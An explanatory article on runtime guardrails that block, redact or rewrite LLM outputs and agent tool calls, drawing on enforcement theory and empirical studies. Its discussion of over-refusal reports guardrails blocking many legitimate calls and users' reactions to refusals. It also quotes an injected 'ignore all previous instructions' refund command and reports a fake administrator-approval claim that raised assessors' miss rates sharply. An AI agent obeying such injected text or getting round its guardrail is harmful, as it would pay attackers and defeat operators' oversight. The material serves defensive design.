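# Runtime guardrails that rewrite unsafe AI outputs, and geometric representations of policy

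## What it means to correct an output instead of blocking it

A guardrail is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs while the system runs and can intervene. Companies add guardrails to large language models because training does not reliably keep a model within the company's rules. Most guardrails block the output, so the user gets a refusal or an error. Others correct it, for example by blacking out a phone number, replacing a paragraph, lowering the amount in a payment order, or altering the model's internal computation so that it produces different text.

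Some of these systems represent their rules geometrically, as a region of a mathematical space, and treat outputs inside the region as allowed. A system can use this region to judge an output, change it, or both. A system that can measure exactly how far an output lies outside the region may still have no way to move it inside.

### The path of a payload

The payload is whatever the model is about to deliver. In a chat product, this is text for a person. An agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, also produces tool calls. Each call contains the name of a function, such as one that issues refunds, and the arguments to run it with. The policy is the set of written rules that a payload must obey. (Reinforcement learning researchers also use "policy" for an agent's way of choosing actions, which is called an "action policy" here.) The assessor is the component that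 judges whether a payload breaks the policy. It may be a list of banned words, a small classifier, or a second language model with the policy in its instructions.

Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* (2026) describes how guardrails work in a commercial gateway between a company's applications and the models they call. The gateway sends the user's message through the input guardrails and, if it passes, to the model. It then sends the model's response through the output guardrails before the application receives it. A second language model reads the text of the latest message and returns a verdict. Each guardrail either blocks the request, ending it with an error, or sanitizes the text by redacting or rewriting it in place.

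The blocking guardrails run first, in parallel, and the sanitizing guardrail runs only if none of them blocks the payload. Databricks' ready-made templates correct only personal data. They replace an e-mail address with a placeholder, for example, but block hate speech, weapon instructions and invented citations. An operator who wants the gateway to rewrite unsafe prose has to write the instructions.

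The assessor in this gateway has no access to an agent's tool calls, so those need to be checked elsewhere. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an agent toolkit in which input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Otherwise, an agent in the middle of the chain could make a payment that had not been checked.

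### Two payloads and six responses

Two invented cases illustrate the options. In the first, a shop's support agent is allowed to refund up to 500 without approval, but it proposes refunding 900 to a customer who complains about a faulty appliance. In the second, someone asks a chat assistant how to remove mould from a bathroom and gets a six-paragraph answer. Five paragraphs give sound advice on airing, scrubbing and sealing, but one recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas.

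| Response | The refund of 900 | The mould answer | Who writes the final payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The tool pays 900 | The user reads all six paragraphs | The model |
| Redact | Hardly applies: a refund call without an amount fails | The guardrail cuts the bleach paragraph | The model, minus what the guardrail cut |
| Rewrite | The guardrail changes 900 to 500 | The guardrail replaces the paragraph with a warning | The guardrail, for the altered part |
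| Return for revision | The guardrail holds the call and tells the agent about the limit | The guardrail sends the answer back with its objection | The model, on a new attempt |
| Ask a person | A manager approves, edits or rejects the call | A moderator reads the answer before delivery | The model, or the person who edits |
| Block | No refund; the agent gets an error | The user gets a refusal | Nobody; a developer wrote the stock message |

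Correcting an output can be as crude as deleting a word. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a manual page for a library that checks model outputs, gives the example of a model that produces "damn you!" under a rule against bad language. With the "fix" option, the library deletes the offending word and returns "you!", which satisfies the rule but is useless. With "reask", it sends the model an error message and asks it to try again, up to a limit the developer sets. A combined option applies the fix, repeats the check, and asks the model again only if the fixed text also fails.

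Whether a guardrail blocks a tool call or returns it for revision, the call does not run. The two differ in what happens to the agent next. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a script that stops edits to protected files and passes the reason back so that the agent can try another approach. An OpenAI guardrail library rejects a forbidden tool call by default but lets the agent carry on and explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting halts the run.

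Authorship becomes less clear when a person intervenes. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve a pending tool call, edit its arguments, or reject it with feedback. LangChain labels the message that follows a rejection, but after an edit, nothing on the tool's output shows that someone changed the arguments.

Someone also has to decide how to respond to each kind of violation. *PRIME Guardrails*, a framework presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, puts that decision in the policy. A human-readable file assigns each category of content an action, such as allow, rewrite or refuse, and a deterministic router uses the file and a risk score to select the action.

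### The guardrail as a function

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give a compact formal picture. A model M receives a prompt x and draws an output y. The guardrail G takes y and returns what the user will see, y′ = G(y). A policy function π assigns each output a 1 if it is acceptable and a 0 if it is not. Their definition leaves room for guardrails that modify the output, but all the kinds they go on to test have the same two-branch form:

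- G(y) = y, if the assessor's risk score for y is at or below a threshold τ (or if an assessing model accepts it);
- G(y) = ∅, that is, nothing, otherwise.

A correcting guardrail adds a third branch, G(y) = r(y), where r is a procedure that alters the payload. There is no guarantee that π(r(y)) = 1, so the assessor has to check the payload both before and after the rewrite.

Kumar and colleagues evaluate a guardrail on four measures. Residual risk is the probability that a harmful output passes the policy check. Utility loss is the expected value of U(y) − U(y′), where y is the original output, y′ is the output after the guardrail acts, and U scores how useful an output is for the task. The other two measures are the rate at which the guardrail rejects safe content and the delay it causes. They hypothesize that any attempt to reduce residual risk will increase at least one of the other three.

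When G returns nothing for the mould answer, the user loses all six paragraphs because of one. A good rewrite keeps almost everything useful, and if the assessor was wrong and the paragraph was harmless, the user loses only that paragraph. But a rewrite can leave harmful content behind, for example if a shopping list further up still includes bleach and vinegar "for the mix". A block can't fail this way once it has fired, because it removes the whole answer. Kumar and colleagues cannot settle whether correction avoids the trade-off or only strikes a different balance within it, because they tested no guardrail that corrects outputs. They also work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they compare.

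### Why operators want correction

One reason to correct an output instead of blocking it is that blocking loses content. Another is that when an agent is in the middle of a task, doing nothing also has consequences. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed. If the agent refuses to steer, the refusal causes the crash. The refund is a milder case, where a block leaves a customer who may well be owed 500 with nothing and the agent's job unfinished.

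Correction can be the wrong response, though. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* illustrates layered guardrails that block a message telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. A guardrail that only lowered the refund to the 500-dollar limit would still pay the attacker. A proposed refund of 900 dollars could come from an overgenerous agent or a hijacked one, and the amount alone isn't enough to tell which. The guide lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has proved reliable.

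In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how users react to refusal and to partial help. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and gave each of them eight exchanges with chatbots, 3,840 in all. The questions were neutral in wording, such as a request for classic jokes, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine, benign in half the exchanges and malicious in the other half. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles: flat refusal, refusal with a reason, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and similar reactions.

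Full compliance got the best ratings whatever the imagined motive, which explained almost none of the variation. Every other style lowered the positive ratings, but partial compliance lowered them by less than half as much as flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues also sorted the replies of nine language models into the same five styles and found partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. They also tested reward models, the scoring models that steer a language model's training, and several ranked partial compliance last.

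The result supports correction less firmly than it first appears. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, without mentioning that anything has been withheld. Participants may have liked it partly because they didn't notice that anything was missing. An answer about mould with a visible note that a paragraph is missing might be rated lower, but the study didn't test one. A high rating also doesn't mean that an answer is safe, since participants playing a malicious role were happiest when the chatbot did everything they asked.

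In a later experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, false answers and, for most groups, refusals. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety, and none offered partial help. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but false answers still satisfied them more than refusals did. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised mean satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, which is still near the bottom. With 4 refusals, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. If this carries over to safety refusals, an operator whose guardrail blocks often cannot rely on explanations to keep users satisfied.

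### Training the model to do it itself

A developer can also build the partial answer into the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general, non-operational guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards outputs that score well on the reward r = h × s, where s measures how well the answer keeps to the content policy and h measures how much it helps, whether by doing the task or by pointing to something safer. Both range from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its h is low. OpenAI tested the method by comparing two of its own models that differed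 only in their safety training, with outside reviewers judging their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

An outside rewriter changes a finished payload, so an operator can keep both versions and compare them. A model with safe-completion training writes the cautious answer from the start, so there may be no unsafe draft to compare. Training also fixes the policy in the model's weights, which only the developer can change, and a developer won't train a model on one shop's refund limit. An operator can set that limit in a guardrail around a model from any supplier and change it the same day. The two approaches are easy to combine. Yuan and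 colleagues still found some unsafe answers after their training, and a guardrail can check for those.

### Text as vectors

Treating a policy as a region in space requires a way to turn payloads into points. This is easy for the refund because its amount is already a point on a line. The policy allows amounts from 0 to 500, so 900 falls outside. The allowed range is an example of a safe set, which is the set of actions, states or internal representations that the policy permits. The nearest allowed point is 500, and moving to it changes the payment because the amount is part of the payload.

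Treating text geometrically means representing it as vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. An embedding is a vector, often of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Advice on scrubbing tiles would be close to other cleaning advice and far from a tax form. Hidden states are also vectors, but they are internal to the language model, which computes them layer by layer as it reads and writes and uses them to produce each next fragment of text.

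An engineer might compute the embedding of the mould answer, find that it lies outside a region that represents the policy, and calculate the closest point inside. That point is only a list of numbers, so the user's answer stays the same until another component produces a text to match it. Changing a hidden state while the model is writing, however, alters the words that follow. People sometimes call a region or surface of either embeddings or hidden states a "policy manifold". There is no single agreed way to construct one, so a claim about one such manifold may not hold for another.

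Pandya and colleagues work in a related space, where a vector summarises what an agent has recently observed and done. They divide a correcting guardrail into a monitor that scores the proposed action, a fallback that supplies a safe one, and a rule for switching between the two. They observe that existing guardrails for language models typically provide only the monitor. A policy region in embedding space is also only a monitor unless its designers add a way to use the measured distance to produce a different payload.

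## What a rewriting guardrail can guarantee in theory

Computer scientists studied what one program can enforce on another long before language models had guardrails. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed execution monitors, which watch the steps of a running program and terminate it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. One example policy in the paper forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. It allows everything before the first read, then terminates the program at the first attempt to send.

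A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can undo the violation. The rule about sending is a safety property, but a rule that every paying customer must eventually get the service is not, because the service might still come no matter how long the customer has waited. A monitor can stop a provider that has taken the money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the provider deliver it.

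The monitor must also be able to stop whatever the policy forbids. Schneider gives the counterexample of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after a program is terminated. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later added this limit to the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

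Schneider also considered alternatives to termination. He regarded replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as "not materially different". Another alternative is to notify the program so that it can try a different step, which amounts to returning the payload for revision. A monitor that can notify as well as terminate cannot enforce any more policies than one that can only terminate.

### What editing adds to halting

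Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied more powerful monitors. Besides terminating a program, an edit automaton can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action into the sequence. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows the difference with a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The table applies this policy to two things the refund agent might do.

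| The agent proposes | A monitor that allows payments | A monitor that halts at payments | An edit automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then confirm | Both actions run, as they should | Nothing runs, although the agent was about to comply | It holds the payment back, then releases it when the confirmation arrives |
| Pay, then close the ticket and never confirm | The payment runs and breaks the policy | Nothing runs, so there is no violation | It never releases the payment, and the ticket closes |

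The two cases look the same when the agent proposes the payment. A halting monitor must either allow the payment or stop the agent at that moment, so it will be wrong in one of them. The edit automaton handles both correctly because it can hold the payment back until the cases differ.

Ray's guardrail, however, can't hold a tool call for later. It has to decide on each call before the call runs, and it can't recall money that has left the account, so it can enforce strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. Even when a guardrail can hold a payment until the agent confirms, neither step will ever happen if the agent needs the receipt before it can confirm.

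### Soundness and non-interference

Theorists usually ask two things of an enforcement mechanism. Soundness means that everything it delivers obeys the policy. Non-interference means that a payload which already obeys the policy passes unchanged. With G as the guardrail and π as the policy function, which is 1 for an acceptable payload:

- G is sound if π(G(y)) = 1 for every payload y.
- G does not interfere if G(y) = y whenever π(y) = 1.

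Soundness and non-interference are each easy to achieve alone. A guardrail can be sound by replacing every answer with the support desk's phone number, or avoid interfering by never changing anything.

A rewriter with both properties leaves a payload unchanged if and only if the payload complies with the policy. Non-interference means that a compliant payload comes out unchanged. Soundness means that every output complies, so a payload that comes out unchanged must have complied to begin with. Anyone with such a rewriter could therefore test whether a payload complies by running it through and checking whether it changed. Ray uses the same idea in a proof about tool calls, where the sequences that a perfect guardrail never alters are exactly those the policy allows.

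A perfect rewriter is therefore at least as hard to build as a perfect assessor, and in principle no harder, because a perfect assessor and one acceptable payload are enough to build one. The rewriter passes everything that complies and replaces everything else with the acceptable payload. Neither definition requires a correction to preserve anything useful, so the rewriter could replace all six paragraphs of the mould answer with the support desk's phone number and still satisfy both.

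### Policies that no algorithm can decide

A policy is decidable if some algorithm gives the right verdict on every payload in finite time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that every decidable policy has a guard that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else, and that no undecidable policy has such a guard. They assume that the model can produce any finite string. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted strings.

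Their guards only pass or block, but the impossibility also applies to rewriters. Anyone with a perfect rewriter could make a perfect guard by blocking every payload the rewriter would change, so a perfect rewriter can't exist where a perfect guard doesn't.

Rules about form, such as a list of banned phrases or a refund limit, are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can check any output against them, but rules about what a program will do often aren't. Suppose an agent writes programs, and the policy forbids any program that would delete a customer's records. A program might run a long calculation first and delete the records only if the calculation ends. To judge it, an assessor would have to know whether the calculation ends. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

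A rule against dangerous cleaning advice is harder to classify, because it doesn't define a set of strings until someone specifies which answers count as dangerous. Amer and colleagues have a result about harmful messages, but it concerns an idealised recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They don't claim that it applies to people.

The theorem is also less restrictive in practice than its title suggests. Real systems limit the length of an output, so there are only finitely many forbidden outputs and a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. No general method can construct these lists for an undecidable policy. The theorem also treats all strings equally, regardless of how often a model produces them. Amer and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden output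 and almost never blocks a permitted one. It passes the permitted members of a large finite set of likely outputs and blocks everything else, though no single algorithm can build such a guard from every finite set. They conclude that nobody can promise perfect enforcement of every policy, but a particular guardrail could still work well.

### Safe because it alters too much

An operator can regain soundness by giving up non-interference. For example, a rewriter could replace every answer that mentions a cleaning chemical with a chemist-approved leaflet, so no recipe for chlorine gas would get through. But the user would lose the five good paragraphs about mould, and someone who asked how to bleach a shirt would get the leaflet too.

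For some undecidable policies, no algorithm can list all the harmless programs without also listing harmful ones. Amer and colleagues prove that under such a policy, any system that emits only permitted strings leaves out infinitely many of them. A model with a sound rewriter attached is such a system, even if the rewriter is free to interfere, so some harmless programs will never reach the user in their original wording, whatever the model drafts.

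Unlike a judge, a rewriter doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It can insert a check before each instruction that might break the policy, so that the program halts if it is about to do so. Schneider describes prototypes that built monitors into Intel machine code and Java programs this way. The altered program obeys the policy whatever the original would have done, and it takes the same actions as the original if the original was harmless.

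This doesn't contradict the earlier derivation, because the rewriter also changes the text of harmless programs while preserving what they do. Comparing the text before and after therefore no longer shows whether the original complied. For many practical purposes, preserving behavior is the better kind of non-interference, since a user who runs a script to tidy a folder cares that it tidies the folder and probably won't mind a few extra lines.

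The method works only if the harm consists of an action that a check can catch. Amer and colleagues make the same distinction for monitors. A monitor can be perfect if the policy names the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. If delivering a text is itself the harm, someone still has to judge the text. For example, if a paragraph recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, the injury happens when a reader does so at home, where no inserted check will run.

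### Tool calls that nobody can undo

Ray adapts this theory to agents, using the example of an assistant that sends e-mail and transfers money. The assistant must never e-mail personal data to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user has revoked its access. Ray acknowledges that much of the mathematics is older. Ray's contribution is working out which parts apply to which difficulties. No single theorem covers an agent that has all of these difficulties at once.

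The basic theorem deals with irreversible effects. It assumes that the guardrail always answers the questions in its rules correctly, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data, and that blocking a call has no effect on the outside world. A guardrail can then enforce a policy soundly and without interference if and only if the policy is a safety property that an automaton with a suitable memory can check step by step. The assistant's three rules meet this condition, but a guardrail can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment in this way, because it has to decide before each call runs.

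Allowing the guardrail to rewrite calls does not let it enforce any more policies, but it can make mistakes less harmful to the user. Suppose an assessor wrongly flags 10% of acceptable calls, and a rewrite harms the user at most 30% as much as a block. If the guardrail rewrites those calls instead of blocking them, the expected harm per acceptable call falls from 0.10 to at most 0.03 of the harm from a block. The safety guarantee holds only if the rewritten call is itself allowed at that point in the sequence.

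Ray's measure of lost usefulness counts only interference with acceptable calls. On this measure, lowering a refund from 900 to 500 is no better than blocking it, even if the customer was owed 500. The theory therefore leaves out much of the reason to correct a refund rather than block it.

### When the assessor can be wrong

Lowering the threshold on a real assessor's risk score catches more violations but stops more acceptable calls. For a single decision, Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result that identifies the rule with the fewest false alarms for a given rate of misses. Adding more rules or layers that use the same information can't improve on that rule. The theorem assumes that the guardrail's own behaviour doesn't affect the information it receives.

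Knowing where an instruction came from can help an assessor recognise an unauthorised tool call. In one of Ray's experiments, assessors scored 123 pairs of tool calls. Each pair had the same call and instruction text, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. An assessor with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored the rest as ties.

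An operator can also get a statistical guarantee by calibrating the threshold on known violations. Let δ be the largest share of unsafe episodes the operator will tolerate, and H the number of steps in an episode. If the threshold keeps the average chance of missing a violation below δ/H at each step, then on average no more than δ of episodes will be unsafe. The guarantee holds only if violations in use resemble those in the calibration set, meaning that the two are statistically exchangeable.

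The guarantee requires more data or makes the system less useful. With a limit of 5% over 20 steps, the guardrail may miss only 0.25% of violations at each step. Ray's procedure then needs at least 399 examples of violations before it allows any call. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps, H, but the operator then needs a set of complete episodes that resemble those in use.

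Ray tried the single-step procedure with 23 assessors on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. At a 5% limit, every assessor blocked every instruction, because the calibration sets contained too few violations. At 10%, the assessor Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. The assessors saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, and only 35 of the 132 were violations, so these figures are a poor guide to how a deployed guardrail would perform. They do show that a guarantee based on a small sample can require blocking many acceptable instructions.

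### Agents that react

Blocking a call can change what the agent does next, so a test on recorded calls may not predict how a guardrail will perform in use. Ray proves this with two agents that behave identically without a guardrail and get identical scores from an assessor. If the guardrail blocks the first call, one agent moves on to something acceptable, while the other tries a new call that may break the policy. The assessor's score carries no information, so a guardrail that must let no violation through must also block the new call. If each doubtful call has an even chance of being acceptable, the guardrail blocks an average of 0.5 acceptable calls per episode for the agent that moves on and 1 for the agent that tries again.

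Ray's method calculates the best possible trade-off when the designer has an accurate finite model of how the agent reacts. Few operators will have one for a language-model agent. In a small example with one retry and a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, a guardrail that used the whole history stopped an average of 0.55 acceptable calls per episode, compared with 1.14 for one that applied a fixed threshold at each step.

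Ray also ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a guardrail. With the 3-billion-parameter assessor, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the guardrail blocked 78% of calls and the agent completed 18% of tasks instead of 25%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those 5 as evidence that blocking can lead an agent to take actions it would not otherwise have taken.

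These guardrails only blocked outputs, but an agent can also react to a rewrite. If it requests a refund of 900 and sees that only 500 was paid, it may request the remaining 400. A rule that checks each call separately would allow both payments.

### Open-ended data and hostile text

A tool call can name any recipient and any amount, so a guardrail may have to keep a running total for each of an unlimited number of recipients. It can do this as long as someone has written the rule in a form that an automaton can follow. Checking the rules is harder. If the rules can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no algorithm can determine in general whether a set of rules would ever block anything.

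Ray restores this check by requiring that counters only increase and that rules compare them only with fixed numbers. An analysis then doesn't need to track exact totals beyond the cap, and when a limit applies to each recipient separately, it needs to consider only one recipient. Spending caps and quotas fit these restrictions, but a rule that a customer's refunds may not exceed her purchases does not, because it compares two running totals.

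Agents also read text from strangers, and some of it may reach the assessor. Ray assumes that an attacker can change only a limited amount of what the assessor reads, and that this raises the chance of a miss by at most η at each step. Over H steps, the limit on unsafe episodes then rises from δ to δ + Hη. When Ray added a 16-token claim of an administrator's approval, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 assessors. With an increase of 20 points over 20 steps, Hη is 4, and any limit above 1 allows every episode to be unsafe.

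An operator can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, but this causes more false alarms. It also requires a proven upper limit on η that is below δ/H. Ray's experiments don't provide that limit, because they only show that an attack can do at least the damage measured, and a better attack might do more.

### Making the smallest correction

Shield synthesis addresses how far a correction should go, which soundness and non-interference leave open. A designer supplies a formal specification and a finite model of the system's environment, and an algorithm uses them to build a shield. The shield checks each output before it takes effect and changes it only when necessary, and as little as possible, to keep the system within its specification. Ray traces shields to work by Bloem and colleagues in 2015 and Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, and presents the guardrail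 for tool calls as a descendant of theirs. Later researchers extended the idea to environments that behave randomly.

Ray's theory assumes that blocking is safe at every step. That assumption fails in Pandya and colleagues' example of a car heading towards an obstacle, where doing nothing causes a crash. A shield for the car has to act while there is still room to brake. The algorithm therefore works out in advance which situations still allow the car to stay safe, and the shield corrects any output that would take the car out of those situations.

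Which deviation is smallest depends on how the designer measures deviation. For the refund, the obvious measure is the difference between the amounts. For the car, the designer could count how many times the shield intervenes or add up how much it changes the controls each time. Counting favours braking hard once, while adding up the changes might favour braking lightly several times.

A shield also needs conditions that a program can check without error. A payment tool nearly meets this requirement, because its limits are numbers and a program can check a repaired call before it runs. For the mould answer, the shield would need an infallible test for dangerous advice and a way to measure how far a replacement paragraph departs from the original.

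## Rewriting text answers in a loop of assessment and revision

Because a rewrite can itself break the policy, guardrails that rewrite text usually work in a loop, which starts from the user's prompt x and the model's draft answer y₀:

1. The assessor reads the current version, yₖ. If it finds no violation, the guardrail delivers that version.
2. Otherwise the assessor names the fault, fₖ. This may be a list of offending words, the number of a broken rule or a written explanation.
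3. If the guardrail has already made K rewrites, it gives up and returns a refusal.
4. If not, an editor produces a new version, yₖ₊₁ = r(x, yₖ, fₖ), and the guardrail returns to step 1.

In the mould answer, the assessor flags a paragraph that recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. The editor replaces the paragraph with a warning never to combine them. On its second reading, the assessor finds that an earlier shopping list still includes both products "for the mix", so the editor removes that line. The assessor finds no problems on its third reading, and the user gets the answer with two changes. If the limit had been one rewrite, the user would have got a refusal, even though only one line still had to be removed.

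*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) allows one rewrite, while *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) allows three. PolicyMem, covered later under embedding spaces, has its own version of the loop. Databricks' gateway has no loop, and its blocking guardrails run before the rewrite, so none of them checks the rewritten text.

The loop can guarantee only that the assessor accepts the final text. More attempts give the editor more chances to fix the fault, but they also give the assessor more chances to miss it. Suppose the editor keeps producing harmful versions and the assessor misses 5% of them, independently each time. The chance that a harmful version reaches the user is 5% with one rewrite and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three.

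### Redaction, substitution and free rewriting

Redaction, the simplest rewrite, works when the harm lies entirely in a particular span of text. Removing the digits of a phone number solves the problem, but a reader who sees "mix bleach with [REMOVED]" may try to guess the missing ingredient, and some guesses are dangerous.

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), chooses which fragments of a text to edit by hiding one at a time and measuring how much the unsafe score changes. It selects those with the largest effect.

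A language model asked to redact text may change more than it was told to. Databricks' gateway prompts the model for a verdict and, if there is a violation, for the whole text with the replacements made. Nothing in this arrangement prevents the model from changing other words, even if the instructions mention only names and addresses.

In rule-based substitution, a developer writes the replacements in advance. One rule might keep only the last four digits of a card number, and another might replace any paragraph about mixing cleaning products with a standard warning. A chemist can approve the warning before any user reads it. But the rules cover only the faults the developer foresaw.

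A language model that is allowed to rewrite the whole text can deal with faults that nobody foresaw. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, soften 60 abusive or offensive sentences in two ways. In one, the model was to rewrite only the harmful spans, which people had marked for it. In the other, it could change the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared each pair without knowing which version was which. The free rewrite got the most votes for 39 sentences and the confined edit for 15, with no winner for 6.

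The confined edit turned "You're a fucking waste of space" into "You're a waste of space", which is still an insult, while the free rewrite turned it into "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." Free rewriting went too far with another sentence, turning an accusation of fraud into an offer to clear up a misunderstanding. The most common reason for voting for a free rewrite was that the confined edit had left too much harm, and the most common reason for voting for a confined edit was that the free rewrite had changed too much.

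These were single insults rather than chatbot answers several paragraphs long. The confined editor also relied on spans marked by hand, whereas a deployed guardrail would have to find them itself.

### Models trained to correct other models

A developer can also train a model for the single job of correcting other models' answers. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, built a training set in which each example has a question x, an original answer yₒ and a corrected answer y_c. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections and left acceptable answers as they were. Training then minimizes

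−E[log μ(y_c | yₒ, x)],

where μ is the probability that the correction model assigns to the corrected answer, given the question and the original. Before this stage, the model practises on examples where the right output is an exact copy of the original answer. This warm-up improved the final results.

Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an answer is easier than producing one, so a small model can correct a large one. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and attached each, without retraining, to 11 models, including GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter corrector raised harmlessness by an average of 23.8%. The paper's abstract also reports a 68.9% gain in helpfulness, which matches the average for two dialogue tests of empathy and reasoning. On the two sets of safety questions, helpfulness rose by 21.9%.

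Models that were already cautious gained less. For Llama2-70B-Chat, harmlessness improved by 2.4% on one set of safety questions and 4.1% on the other, but helpfulness fell by 6.6% on the second set. Ji and colleagues also compared their correction model with self-critique, where the original model reviews and revises its own answer. For GPT-4, self-critique improved helpfulness more (27% against 17%), while the correction model improved harmlessness more (27% against 15%).

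They also found a direction in the correction model's hidden states that controls how heavily it edits. Adding a multiple of this vector produced larger corrections, and subtracting it produced text closer to the original answer. Geometry does change the output here, but the vector controls only the amount of editing and doesn't represent the rules the answer has to obey.

Later correction models work on smaller units of text or have a more explicit way to leave acceptable text unchanged. *Stream Aligner* (2025) copies or rewrites an answer one sentence at a time, and the original model continues from the corrected text, so an early mistake is less likely to affect the rest. The correction model in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) returns an empty string if it finds no harm. *AgentBoundary* (2026) extends the approach to agents. It corrects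 the thought an agent writes before an action, and the agent then chooses the action again.

### RAIL Guard

Verma and colleagues work for Responsible AI Labs, which distributes RAIL Guard. The system scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- fairness
- safety
- reliability, which includes factual accuracy
- transparency, such as citing sources and admitting limits
- privacy
- accountability, which includes acknowledging that an AI wrote the answer
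- inclusivity
- user impact, meaning how far the answer helps

A quick assessment combines small classifiers with simple rules. A slower one uses a language model to explain each score and suggest improvements. The two assessments correlated only moderately (0.46). If an answer scores below a threshold, an editor tries to improve it using the scores and explanations.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,200 prompts from six fields, including healthcare, law and programming. Of the 4,276 usable answers, 426 (10.0%) scored below 7 overall. The share below 7 ranged from 5.4% for Gemini to 17.0% for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 had too few valid answers in two fields for a fair comparison.

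Only 0.9% of the answers failed on safety, while 93.0% failed on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity. Programming answers made up 175 of the 426 failures. The second experiment tried to repair those 426 answers, so it mostly tests general quality and offers little evidence about repairing dangerous text like the paragraph on bleach.

It compared three methods, each with up to three attempts. The baseline discards the answer and asks the same model again without feedback. In the second method, a safety-tuned "safe model" rewrites the answer. In the third, the answer goes back to the original model, which revises it using the feedback.

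| | Discard and ask again | Safe model rewrites | Original model revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, counting all eight dimensions | 49.1% | 96.9% | 60.3% |
| Passed, leaving out transparency, accountability and inclusivity | 79.8% | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Median number of attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Final score out of 10 | 6.72 | 7.24 | 6.71 |
| Usefulness out of 5 (4.70 before repair) | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.78 |

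Verma and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 96.9% and 49.1%, which is based on scores from RAIL Guard's own evaluator. No people checked those scores, and the safe model was instructed to satisfy the same eight dimensions that the evaluator scored. GPT-5.2, one of the four models under test, also rated the safe model's rewrites 22.3% less useful than the originals.

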